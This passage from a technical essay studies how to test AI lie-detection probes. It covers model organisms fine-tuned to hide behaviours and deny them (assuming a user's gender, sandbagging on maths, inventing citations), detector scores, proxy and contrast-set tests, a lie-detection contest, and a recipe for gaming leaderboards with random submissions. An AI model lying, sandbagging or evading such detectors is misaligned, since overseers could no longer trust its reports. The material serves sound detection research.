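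A low score on data like these doesn't refute a probe, because even a probe that detected lies perfectly could score low if enough labels were wrong. But if a perfect detector would score 0.77 on the same data and the tested probe scores 0.52 on a large sample, wrong labels explain only part of the shortfall. They could fully explain a score well below 0.5 only if more labels were wrong than right, averaged over the two classes.

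A high score can also be misleading. Suppose the human annotator was right in all 12 of her disagreements with GPT-5, and the errors were equally common among lies and honest answers. Then m and k are both about 0.18, and a perfect lie detector would score about 0.82. Hopkins's detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. A detector can score higher than a perfect one by learning the patterns behind the labels, including the mistaken labels. The estimate is rough because it relies on one annotator and 65 examples, but it shows that a detector can match the labels better while being worse at detecting lies.

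Von Klinski's data have a related problem even where the labels are correct by their own definition. At first, all the false answers came from a model in character and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character prompt. A probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.862, which fell to 0.438 when von Klinski's team put the true and false answers under the same character prompt. If the statements made in character are not lies, the 0.862 is no evidence about lying, because a probe that detected role-play would have scored just as high.

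### Models with verified beliefs

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed that belief, or taught the model to produce the words without any belief about the sky's colour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found that, in most of them, there was limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies. Several of the teams that built these models had checked only for the intended behaviour, often because they wanted to test auditing methods in general.

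The base model may be part of the cause. Many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which, without any special training, falsely admitted to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17 to 27 per cent of questions across three sets, according to the summary of *Did you lie?* on the forum LessWrong. These false confessions may reflect confusion rather than lying, which would make labels based on the model's reports about itself less reliable.

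Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours: assuming the user is female, assuming the user is male, underperforming on mathematics questions in English, and four habits such as inventing citations about AI safety or promoting themselves over rival systems. Each behaviour has a version on both base models, except for one whose Qwen 3.5 version did not lie consistently.

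To build each organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, including how to reason about it privately and deny it in the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, and the base model answered them with the prompt in place. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the results. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on these answers and the reasoning.

To verify that the models held the hidden belief, they kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly expressed it, for example by saying that the model knew the user was female but should deny this. But training had taught the models to write such reasoning, so it could be recitation. They therefore also set tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb endings depend on the speaker's gender.

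The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms behaved as intended in 60 per cent of such cases and the Qwen 3.6 ones in 78 per cent. The Liars' Bench model meant to assume a male user did so in 49 per cent, and an earlier model meant to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23 per cent. A model with a consistent belief about the user's gender could still score below 100 per cent, because it can sometimes translate without revealing a gender. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems.

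This second check covered only the gender and mathematics organisms, which are 6 of the 13. For the other 7, the evidence of belief is mainly the written reasoning.

### Four detectors on ordered and trained-in lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also built a large test of lies ordered by prompts, called Varied Deception. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or 64 that induce lies. Half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They compared four detectors:

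- The instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's design.
- The follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Its training data include models that confess and models told to deny everything.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes over no.
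- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning and the answer but not the prompt that set up the lie.

They trained new versions of the first three detectors for each model and set the cut-offs so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. The table gives median balanced accuracies for lies the models were told to tell and lies they were trained to tell, along with the AUROCs.

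| Detector | Balanced accuracy, ordered | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, ordered | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge had balanced accuracies of 0.97 and 0.95 on ordered lies by the two base models, and 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The other detectors' separate results for the base models differ somewhat from the medians in the table. For instance, the follow-up probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the base models' ordered lies, and its decline would be steeper if measured from those scores instead of the median.

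The instruction-pair probe is almost useless on trained-in lies at its chosen cut-off, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranks lies above honest answers more often than not. Part of its failure therefore comes from a badly placed cut-off. The share of lies a probe catches can depend heavily on how the cut-off is set. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in how Goldowsky-Dill's released code set the cut-off, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

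Trained-in lies differ from the trivia lies in both subject and origin. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave the base Qwen 3.5 model the gender secret in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie even when a prompt orders it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its decline was caused by fine-tuning rather than the subject of the lie. The two dimensions of Liars' Bench allow this sort of comparison, though this one covers only one behaviour on one base model.

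A gender organism is asked 78 questions about the user's gender, where it lies by denying any knowledge, and 80 about matters such as the user's age, where the same denial is honest. A detector therefore can't succeed by recognising denials. But all the lies concern gender and none of the honest answers do, so a detector that responded to the topic would score better than it should. The test set for the four other habits is less prone to this problem, because it includes questions about all four, and one organism can honestly answer a question that another lies about.

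All four detectors tended to detect ordered lies better in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlations between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the judge's improvement must come from having reasoning to read, since it scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning. The trend doesn't show that detection of trained-in lies improves with capability, because those tests used only two closely related models.

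### What verification leaves in doubt

Smith and colleagues had already considered using a model's written reasoning as a source of labels. They think this is sound for current models, but point out that such a test contains only deception that the model puts into words. A detector might respond to the verbal plan and miss a lie told without one. The judge's score of 0.82 is open to this objection because Cooney and colleagues selected the lies by reading the same reasoning that the judge reads, a bias they acknowledge.

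The translation test reduces the worry that a model merely recites its reasoning, but a model could also pass it out of habit. A model fine-tuned on many answers addressed to a woman might learn to use feminine endings in general, without having a belief about the user that it consults and then hides. The reasoning the model writes when it makes the denial makes this less likely for the selected answers, but doesn't rule it out, because the same training produced that reasoning.

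The organisms may also resemble models instructed to lie more than a model that had learned to lie by itself, because they learned from answers written with a prompt in place. Nobody trained these models to evade the detectors, which Cooney and colleagues recommend doing in future tests.

How much these doubts matter depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, it is acceptable for a detector to track something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, and an AUROC of 0.75 can be of some help. The strong hope requires verified beliefs, a requirement that Cooney and colleagues consider circular. Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says already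 means detecting a lie, so the test set leaves out the lies that no existing method can expose, for which a new detector would be most valuable.

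## Test sets selected or built to make a probe fail

A tester who suspects that a probe follows a proxy can look for data on which it should fail. She can do this in three ways, which all tend to lower scores but test different claims. Picking the existing datasets on which similar detectors do worst measures the probe's average performance under difficult conditions. Writing examples that separate the concept from a particular proxy tests whether the probe depends on that proxy. Having a program search a large pool for failures tests whether the probe fails on anything in the pool.

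### Keeping the hardest of 69 shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) worried that people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to very hard ones. In *Generalization Analogies*, they built 69 distribution shifts to study how training on one kind of question carries over to another. Each shift has a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Every example pairs an instruction with two responses, and a classifier has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. ChatGPT generated at least part of most of the datasets.

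Some of the shifts are meant only to be extreme, such as from Python programming to US history or from English to Spanish. Others test for a specific failure. In one of these, the better response is always shorter in the training data and longer in the test data. In another, the instruction mentions a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it.

LLaMA-30B fine-tuned on Python problems was 84 per cent accurate on US history, but models trained on Python scored only 59 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 42 per cent when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. The two lower scores cast doubt on whether fine-tuning had taught the model to judge if a response follows instructions, which the US history score alone would suggest. Better responses are often also more predictable text, so choosing the response with the lower perplexity, without any training, was right 78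 per cent of the time on the source datasets of the extreme shifts. Across all the targets, the fine-tuned models agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of examples and were right on only 66 per cent.

Clymer and colleagues doubt that the models had learned perplexity. If they had, the models should have shared more of the perplexity rule's mistakes when the rule worked well on their training data, but this correlation was weak (r = 0.2). The models may instead have learned to favour something common in internet text, such as a helpful persona.

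"Generalization Analogies" selected 15 of its 69 distribution shifts for a benchmark called GENIES. The aim was to choose diverse shifts across which standard fine-tuning would generalise poorly. The paper gives no formula for ranking the shifts, so the choice rested partly on judgement. Nine of the 15 are extreme shifts and six are probing ones.

### Reading activations compared with fine-tuning

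The baseline was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Several of the methods compared with it were linear probes. The most successful, Mass Mean Shift, is a difference-of-means probe that uses the 48 attention heads (components of the model's layers) that best separate the training examples. Clymer and colleagues also tested the label-free method from Burns and colleagues that had earlier failed on negated sentences.

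They scored each method by how much it improved on the perplexity rule:

differential elicitation = (S − Z)/T

S is the method's accuracy on the target, Z is the perplexity rule's accuracy, and T is the accuracy of the best method when trained on target data. If these are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.95, the score is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.95, or 21 per cent. The table's first column of figures gives ordinary accuracy and the others give differential elicitation, all as percentages.

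| Method | Accuracy when trained on the target | GENIES average | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Label-free method | 53 | 4 | −20 | 16 |
| Random baseline | 50 | −1 | −24 | 8 |

Mass Mean Shift beat fine-tuning by 8 points on the benchmark, but the two tied on extreme shifts. However, the individual results for the 15 shifts average about 15 per cent for Mass Mean Shift and 8 per cent for fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In those results, almost all of Mass Mean Shift's lead comes from two shifts, the one that reverses the role of length and one about sycophancy. The methods are nearly level across the other 13.

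Mass Mean Shift scored 63 per cent on the length shift, where fine-tuning scored 0 and the random baseline scored 52. The perplexity rule almost always picks the wrong response there, so guessing does much better. The label-free method had the highest score on the probing shifts, although it barely beat guessing even when trained on the target data. When a test set is built to make a popular rule fail, a useless detector can beat a good one that partly follows the rule, so scores need to be compared with chance as well as with each other.

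Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. Yu and colleagues describe image datasets that researchers score by the worst group of examples instead of the average. A worst-group score would be more useful to someone who expects to encounter that group often.

Some of the failures were easy to repair. For most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues examined, replacing about 6 of 650 training examples with target examples completely changed how the fine-tuned model generalised. But the preference for short responses persisted even when 10 per cent of the training examples were target examples.

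### Minimal pairs against a named proxy

Researchers build a contrast set by making small changes to an ordinary test example, usually so that the correct label changes too. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such sets for ten datasets. In one, the task is to decide whether an argument supports a claim. Changing the claim from "uniforms should be worn at school" to "uniforms should be banned at school" turns an argument against the claim into one for it, though almost every word stays the same. Models' accuracy fell by up to 25 per cent on some contrast sets.

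Gardner's team also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a classifier labels every example correctly. This is particularly useful for testing whether a probe follows a named proxy. Suppose each pair contains a true and a false sentence with the same proxy value. Inserting "not" creates such pairs when the proxy is association. A probe that follows the proxy gives both sentences the same label and gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its consistency is 0. Random guessing would also have 50 per cent accuracy, but its consistency would be 25 per cent. A probe that follows truth with 10 per cent random error would have 90 per cent accuracy and 81 per cent consistency.

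Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write contrast sets before releasing it, without checking a model's answers while writing them, because checking would draw them towards that model's quirks. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) generates contrast sets automatically and raises the same concern about bias. Gardner's team are sceptical of automation because a program that can reliably change the correct label often must already be able to do the task.

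They also say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can label every sentence near the original. Contrast sets indeed can't show that a classifier is correct on all of those sentences, but high consistency is still strong evidence that the probe doesn't follow the proxy that the pairs hold constant.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes trained to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. The training data usually contrast benchmark questions with casual requests, so a probe can reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy from format alone. The study adds test questions in a casual format and ordinary requests in a benchmark format. With equal numbers of all four kinds, a probe that uses only format would score 50 per cent.

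Minimal pairs can introduce a new problem if one sentence is in the training set and its near-copy is in the test set. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses 340 pairs for each of several demographic dimensions, and the sentences in a pair differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". It keeps all sentences with the same context, including both members of a pair, on the same side of the training/test split.

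The loss of accuracy that a probe's builder reports can depend more on how the test data were edited than on the type of probe. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were 99 per cent accurate on data like their training data. On paraphrased data, accuracy fell to 82.7 per cent for a linear probe and 90.2 per cent for a small neural network. On cleaned datasets, it fell to about 23 to 30 per cent for all the classifiers, and the paper concludes that they had learned superficial patterns.

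### A test for one named confusion

If a tester can't edit the text but has labels for both the concept and the proxy, she can compare how well the probe predicts each. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposed a procedure for this in January. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology for a measure's ability to avoid capturing something else, as when a questionnaire for depression might really measure anxiety. Coston developed the test for algorithms such as those used in university admissions, but its steps also suit a probe:

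1. Name the concept and the proxy, and label every test example for both.
2. On some of the examples, fit one logistic curve that converts the probe's score into a probability of the concept, and another that converts it into a probability of the proxy.
3. On the remaining examples, measure the error of each probability, for example by the squared difference from the label.
4. Subtract the concept's error from the proxy's and test whether the differences tend to be positive.

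Suppose the concept is truth and the proxy is likely text. For a sentence that is true but unlikely, the two curves give a 0.8 probability of being true and a 0.6 probability of being likely. The squared errors are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, so the difference is 0.32. Four more sentences in this example have differences of 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and −0.05.

For step 4, Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gives each rank the sign of its difference and adds up the signed ranks. The sum is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 13, out of a possible 15. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, a sum of at least 13 would occur in 2 of the 32 possible cases, or 6.25 per cent. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so these five sentences are too few to give a conclusive result.

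Coston presents the procedure as a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a classifier that predicts the proxy at least as well as the concept should rarely pass. Failing doesn't establish that the classifier follows the proxy. When there are several proxies, Coston adjusts the threshold with Holm's correction. This compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, had a p-value of 0.0255 when the proxy was race and about 1 when it was being under 25. With two proxies, the first threshold was 0.025, so COMPAS passed neither test.

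Even with separate curves, the procedure can make a useless score appear to predict race much better than grades, because average squared error depends on how common an outcome is. In Coston's law-school data, 93 per cent of the students are white. After step 2, a score that carried no information would give every student a 0.93 probability of being white, with an average squared error of 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065. For an outcome that half the students achieve, such as above-median grades, its error would be 0.25. Coston's admissions model does rank students by race well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it could have failed the test for race even if it had ranked them poorly.

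The same weakness could make a deception probe look better than it is. If 5 per cent of answers are lies and 50 per cent have the proxy, an uninformative probe would have an error of about 0.048 for lies and 0.25 for the proxy, and would pass easily. A tester should therefore use data in which the concept and the proxy are equally common, and include some examples that have one without the other.

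Even when a probe passes a test fairly, the result supports a weaker claim than high consistency on minimal pairs would, because the probe can predict truth better than likelihood while still relying partly on likelihood.

### Searching for failures

A search casts a wider net than any test against a named proxy, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose a sound probe, meaning one that follows its concept, fails the test on any one shift with probability 0.05, because of a small sample or a few bad labels. If a program tries 60 independent shifts, the chance of at least one failure is

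1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

and the expected number of failures is three. A critic who publishes only the most striking of these has done the reverse of a builder who tries 20 test sets and reports the one that the probe passed.

An unsound probe might follow a proxy that breaks down in a fifth of shifts. If the test catches 90 per cent of these breakdowns and gives a false failure in 5 per cent of the other shifts, the probe's chance of failing any one shift is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

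| Result over 60 shifts | Sound probe | Unsound probe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| No failures | 0.046 | 0.0000003 |
| Expected number of failures | 3 | 13 |

Learning only that the search found at least one failure raises the odds that the probe is unsound by a factor of about 1.05, which is very weak evidence. If the search finds no failures, the odds that the probe is sound rise by a factor of about 140,000. The number of failures is also informative, so a critic should report all of them and the number of shifts tried.

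To check whether a single failure is real, the tester can run the unchanged probe on fresh examples from the same shift. Reusing the old examples would be pointless, because the probe would give them the same scores. A sound probe has about a 14 per cent chance of failing both the search and the retest on at least one of the 60 shifts. Requiring a third failure on more fresh data reduces this to under 1 per cent. The tester can instead use a stricter threshold from the start, such as 0.05/60 for each shift. Someone should also check the new labels by hand, since a labelling rule that was wrong for this shift the first time will be wrong again.

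Real distribution shifts are seldom independent. For example, eight of the 15 in GENIES use the same source dataset. When failures are correlated, the chance of finding at least one is usually lower than 0.95, and several failures may come from one quirk in the shared training data.

Passing every test cannot show that a probe has no failures. If a probe breaks down in one shift out of a hundred, there is a 55 per cent chance that 60 randomly chosen shifts will include no breakdowns. A search aimed at likely weaknesses would do better, but how much better depends on how good the tester's guesses are. A clean pass is also weak evidence that the probe will work on a system optimised against it, because such a system can learn to defeat the probe.

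### Hard for one system or for all

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an automatic filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers, similar to probes, on one model's internal representations of the examples and removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy examples remain. The model that supplies the representations is called the adversary.

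They ran the filter with 18 different adversaries on four datasets. In one of the datasets, MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest adversary.

Such a set can be unfair to the adversary, the model used to filter it. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang's team trained the evaluated models separately from the copies used for filtering, so the penalty reflects weaknesses that models with the same starting weights share. The choice of adversary also changed the order of the other models. Strong adversaries tended to leave examples on which human annotators disagreed, some of which may have been mislabeled.

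In defence of these sets, stronger adversaries lowered almost all scores. Some of the instability in the rankings is also expected, because when all the scores lie between 35 and 45 per cent, a few examples can reorder the models. On two of the other datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, though they doubt that this would help with disputed labels. They also advise against using the adversary to measure a set's difficulty.

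The objection matters less when testing whether a single probe tracks truth than when comparing two probes. A test set that only one probe fails is still good evidence that it doesn't track truth, provided that the labels are right and the failure recurs on fresh data. Comparing two probes requires a test set that nobody chose by looking at only one probe's failures.

GENIES doesn't meet this condition, because Clymer and colleagues chose shifts on which fine-tuning had done poorly and then compared fine-tuning with other methods. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy over 69 shifts. Each method's accuracy is normally distributed across shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between the two methods is 0.5. On the 15 shifts where one method does worst, its accuracy is about 14 points below its average, while the other's is about 7 points below. The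 other method therefore leads by about 7 points on those shifts, even though it is no better overall. Mass Mean Shift's lead on the benchmark is close to that size.

Selection may not explain all of that lead. The averages for extreme and probing shifts differ from the averages for the 15 chosen shifts, so they probably cover the full collection. Mass Mean Shift still leads by 5 points in the average for probing shifts.

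GENIES may also contain disputed labels. In one of its target datasets, the task is to identify which of two comments on an internet forum received more upvotes. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with about 94 per cent of the labels overall, but with only 14 of 23 in this one.

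## A lie-detection contest with test sets chosen by the organisers

Clymer and colleagues chose their hardest shifts after seeing how fine-tuning did on them, which made their later comparison with other methods hard to interpret. A contest can avoid this problem if people other than the contestants build the test data, keep it private and fix the ranking rule in advance. In July 2026, Cadenza Labs, a research group whose members had co-written Liars' Bench, ran such a contest for lie detectors, Aletheia's Quest, with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University service for running remote experiments on the internals of large models.

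The organisers first paid other teams to build the datasets of lies. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for proposals published in March, offered each selected team $10,000, up to $2,000 of computing, and another $15,000 for delivering the dataset agreed with the organisers. Applicants had to explain how they would verify their labels and why the lies should be hard for current detectors to catch. They also had to keep the data private until after the contest. According to the contest website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams built datasets, and the final ranking would depend on average AUROC across all the hidden test sets.

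EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that competed, gives the fullest account of the contest. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The detectors had to find lies told by versions of three models, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller "trusted judge", Qwen 3.5 9B. The white-box track also allowed access to the suspect model's activations. A public leaderboard showed scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, whose contents the teams could not see.

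### What a text-only judge could do

The organisers supplied several baseline detectors. These are average AUROCs over the three model families, calculated from EleutherAI's figures:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, which reads only the text | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Baseline in which the suspect model judges itself | 0.503 | 0.524 |
| Baseline "mean probe" on the suspect's activations | 0.746 | 0.543 |
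| EleutherAI's black-box detector | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's white-box detector | 0.987 | 0.903 |

Someone who only reads the conversation can evidently pick out most of the lies in Iris. A probe that scored equally well might be detecting the model's belief or whatever in the text reveals the lie, since the model has processed that text too. A simple baseline estimates what a detector can score without the ability the tester wants to demonstrate. If that estimate is close to 1, a high score is weak evidence for the ability.

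Iris looked harder under balanced accuracy, the metric the contest leaderboard used for its first three weeks. The baseline judge scored 0.821 on that metric, a result lowered by its badly placed cut-off. It became obvious that Iris was easy only with AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off.

A low baseline score is harder to interpret, because a tester who runs only one weak baseline may mistake an easy test for a hard one. EleutherAI used the same small judge and reached 0.885 on Notus without reading any activations. First it hid the suspect's final reply and had the judge answer the user's question itself. Next it had the judge rewrite the reply as a plain list of factual claims. Finally it asked the judge twice, with the options in opposite orders, whether the reply was honest or deceptive. So a judge with better prompts could find most of the lies in Notus from the text.

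Baseline scores don't carry over from one study to another either. Anthropic found that asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 and did better than truth probes. In the contest, the self-judging baseline averaged only 0.513. Yet Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the final white-box ranking also used the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript, so the performance of self-judging presumably depends a lot on how the model is asked.

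In some tests, the most revealing baseline is one that gives the same answer every time. EIN Presswire's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a press release about a contest to detect AI-generated faces, reports that the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores, but only 50 per cent accuracy, by calling every image fake. The organisers would have found the fault in the fairness measure if they had scored that baseline before the contest.

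Randomly chosen directions in the activations can serve as a baseline for a probe. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of these on each dataset. On the Liars' Bench lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing a dangerous answer, one random direction in 40 had an AUROC of at least 0.926. These lies apparently differ so much in wording from the honest answers that a random direction can separate them. An AUROC of 0.90 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe works well.

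EleutherAI also found that judges could detect some lies when every reply was identical. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was a lie only for the 60 questions the model could answer. Three judges from different model families had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

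Large models learn from much the same text, so if one can answer a question, another usually can too. Whether the small judge knew the answer predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, EleutherAI could not distinguish the remaining signal from chance. A probe tested on these conversations would have to score above 0.82 before its builder could claim that it detected what this particular model knew.

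This result is relevant to a direction that Al Zami and colleagues built by contrasting questions whose answers Llama knows with questions nobody can answer. Among identically worded denials from Llama, the direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.793. But the lies and the honest denials were responses to different questions, and Al Zami and colleagues accept that their result does not show that the direction tracks the model's knowledge.

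### Five probes and 28 datasets

By the fourth week, EleutherAI's white-box detector averaged about 0.945 on the leaderboard. If each of the six combinations of model and dataset had 400 examples, half of them lies, the standard error of that average would be roughly 0.005, so two variants a few thousandths apart would be hard to rank. The team noted that such variants could behave very differently on a new kind of deception, and the final ranking depended on lies that nobody in the team had seen.

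The team therefore assembled its own collection of 28 datasets with 6,168 examples. Some came from Liars' Bench, *Did you lie?* and earlier tests of insider trading and common misconceptions, and the team wrote others. Their topics included sandbagging, secret-keeping, concealment by AI agents, and hallucinations.

EleutherAI had trained more than ten linear probes, mostly difference-of-means probes on the organisers' development data. Probes repeatedly did well on those data but fell towards chance on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team ran five of its probes, frozen, on the wider battery. Each was excellent on some datasets but ranked lies below honest answers on at least one other, by a statistically significant margin.

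A single failure in a search over many shifts is weak evidence. With 27 independent datasets and a 2.5 per cent chance of a false inversion on each, about half of all probes with no signal would show at least one. Five out of five is harder to attribute to chance, though the probes shared training data and so were not independent. One of the organisers' baselines is a clearer case. It scored 0.854 on Qwen's answers in Iris and 0.338 on Gemma's, which, with 400 examples, is more than five standard errors below chance.

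EleutherAI responded by using only one linear probe in its final entry, and only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. The rest of its white-box detector relied on the text judge and on asking the suspect model about its own honesty. The battery was a sensible guide to development, but it could not serve as an independent test because the team had chosen the datasets and used them to improve its detector.

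### How a test becomes easy by accident

The organisers had asked for lies that were hard to detect, so they presumably did not intend Iris to be easy. One likely reason it was easy is that the labels had to be reliable. A tester has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is simplest for well-known facts. EleutherAI gives an example lie from each of 23 development sets, and a judge needs only general knowledge to catch lies like these. It describes 21 as terse factual lies and two as theatrical, including one in which Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta".

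Cooney and colleagues had to verify beliefs for their own test. They suggest that a lie detectable in several ways may also be easier to detect by any other method.

Shared wording has a similar effect. When one author writes both the training and test prompts, the same phrases and sentence patterns tend to appear in both, and a probe that has learned them will transfer for that reason. Al Zami and colleagues first built their knowledge direction with a prompt template from Liars' Bench, including its standard denial, and then rebuilt it without that template. Its average transfer AUROC fell from 0.799 to 0.614 on Mistral Small 24B, but only from 0.823 to 0.791 on Llama. They could find out how much the template had helped in each model only by rebuilding the direction.

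A probe's builder can also make a test easier after the data exist, by choosing the layer that scores best on them. Al Zami and colleagues had decided in advance to read each model's middle layer. On Qwen2.5 72B, the role-play direction they had extended with ten characters scored near chance at that layer. It reached 0.852 at a much later layer, which they found only by looking through the results. They disclosed that they had chosen this layer afterwards; otherwise, a reader would have taken a failure for a success. Moving the cut-off after seeing the scores, or leaving out the datasets on which a probe failed, can also make the probe look better than it is.

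### Scoring repeatedly on one leaderboard

During the main phase of the contest, a team could submit every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if the team never sees an example. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant with no detector at all could exploit this. Suppose the leaderboard reports accuracy on 400 examples, half of them lies:

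1. Submit 200 sets of random answers.
2. Keep the 100 or so that score above 50 per cent.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the sets that remain.

A set that scores above 50 per cent matches the hidden answers slightly more often than not, and voting combines these small advantages. With k sets kept and n examples, the expected accuracy of the vote is about

Φ(0.8·√(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 100 and n = 400, this is about 65 per cent. With 800 submissions and 400 kept, it is about 79 per cent. On fresh examples the same procedure would still score 50 per cent.

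Honest teams overfit more slowly, by keeping whichever changes happen to raise the score. EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. If 26 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or 0.01. That is far too little to explain the rise in the black-box average from the baseline's 0.758 to EleutherAI's 0.926, but it could affect the order of the leaders. On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI after a rapid series of small improvements, finishing at about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

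Limiting submissions reduces the risk, but contestants can still learn a lot from a few well-designed ones. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes an entry to a contest on detecting vehicles and pedestrians from laser scans, where the total score combined detection with realism. The contestants deliberately zeroed their detection results so that they could calculate their exact realism score from the total. They made six such submissions, which looked like failures to their rivals, and changed their final settings twice based on the results.

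Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. They proved that the leaderboard then stays accurate even after a very large number of submissions, because most submissions reveal no new score. Keeping the test data secret is not enough if the organisers return every score. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* runs submitted code on unreleased data, but scores submissions continuously for three months before a final scoring pass.

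Private test sets sometimes reveal weaknesses in methods that did well on public data. A 2020 contest to detect deepfake videos attracted 2,114 participants and 35,109 models. According to Biometric Update's *some surprising questions fewer insights after deepfake detection challenge*, some models that did well on the public data did worse on the private set. Nobody knew exactly why, but one guess was that the contest's videos differed subtly from genuine deepfakes.

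Larger comparisons suggest that contestants seldom overfit badly to the examples on a leaderboard. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs using the same procedure as the original ImageNet test set, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent, but the classifiers that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the test set.

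Testing probes on fresh examples from the same source would therefore probably correct only a small error. A detector can be well adapted to the kinds of lie in Iris and Notus without memorising anything about their examples, and only testing it on data from another source can reveal this.

### What happened on the hidden sets

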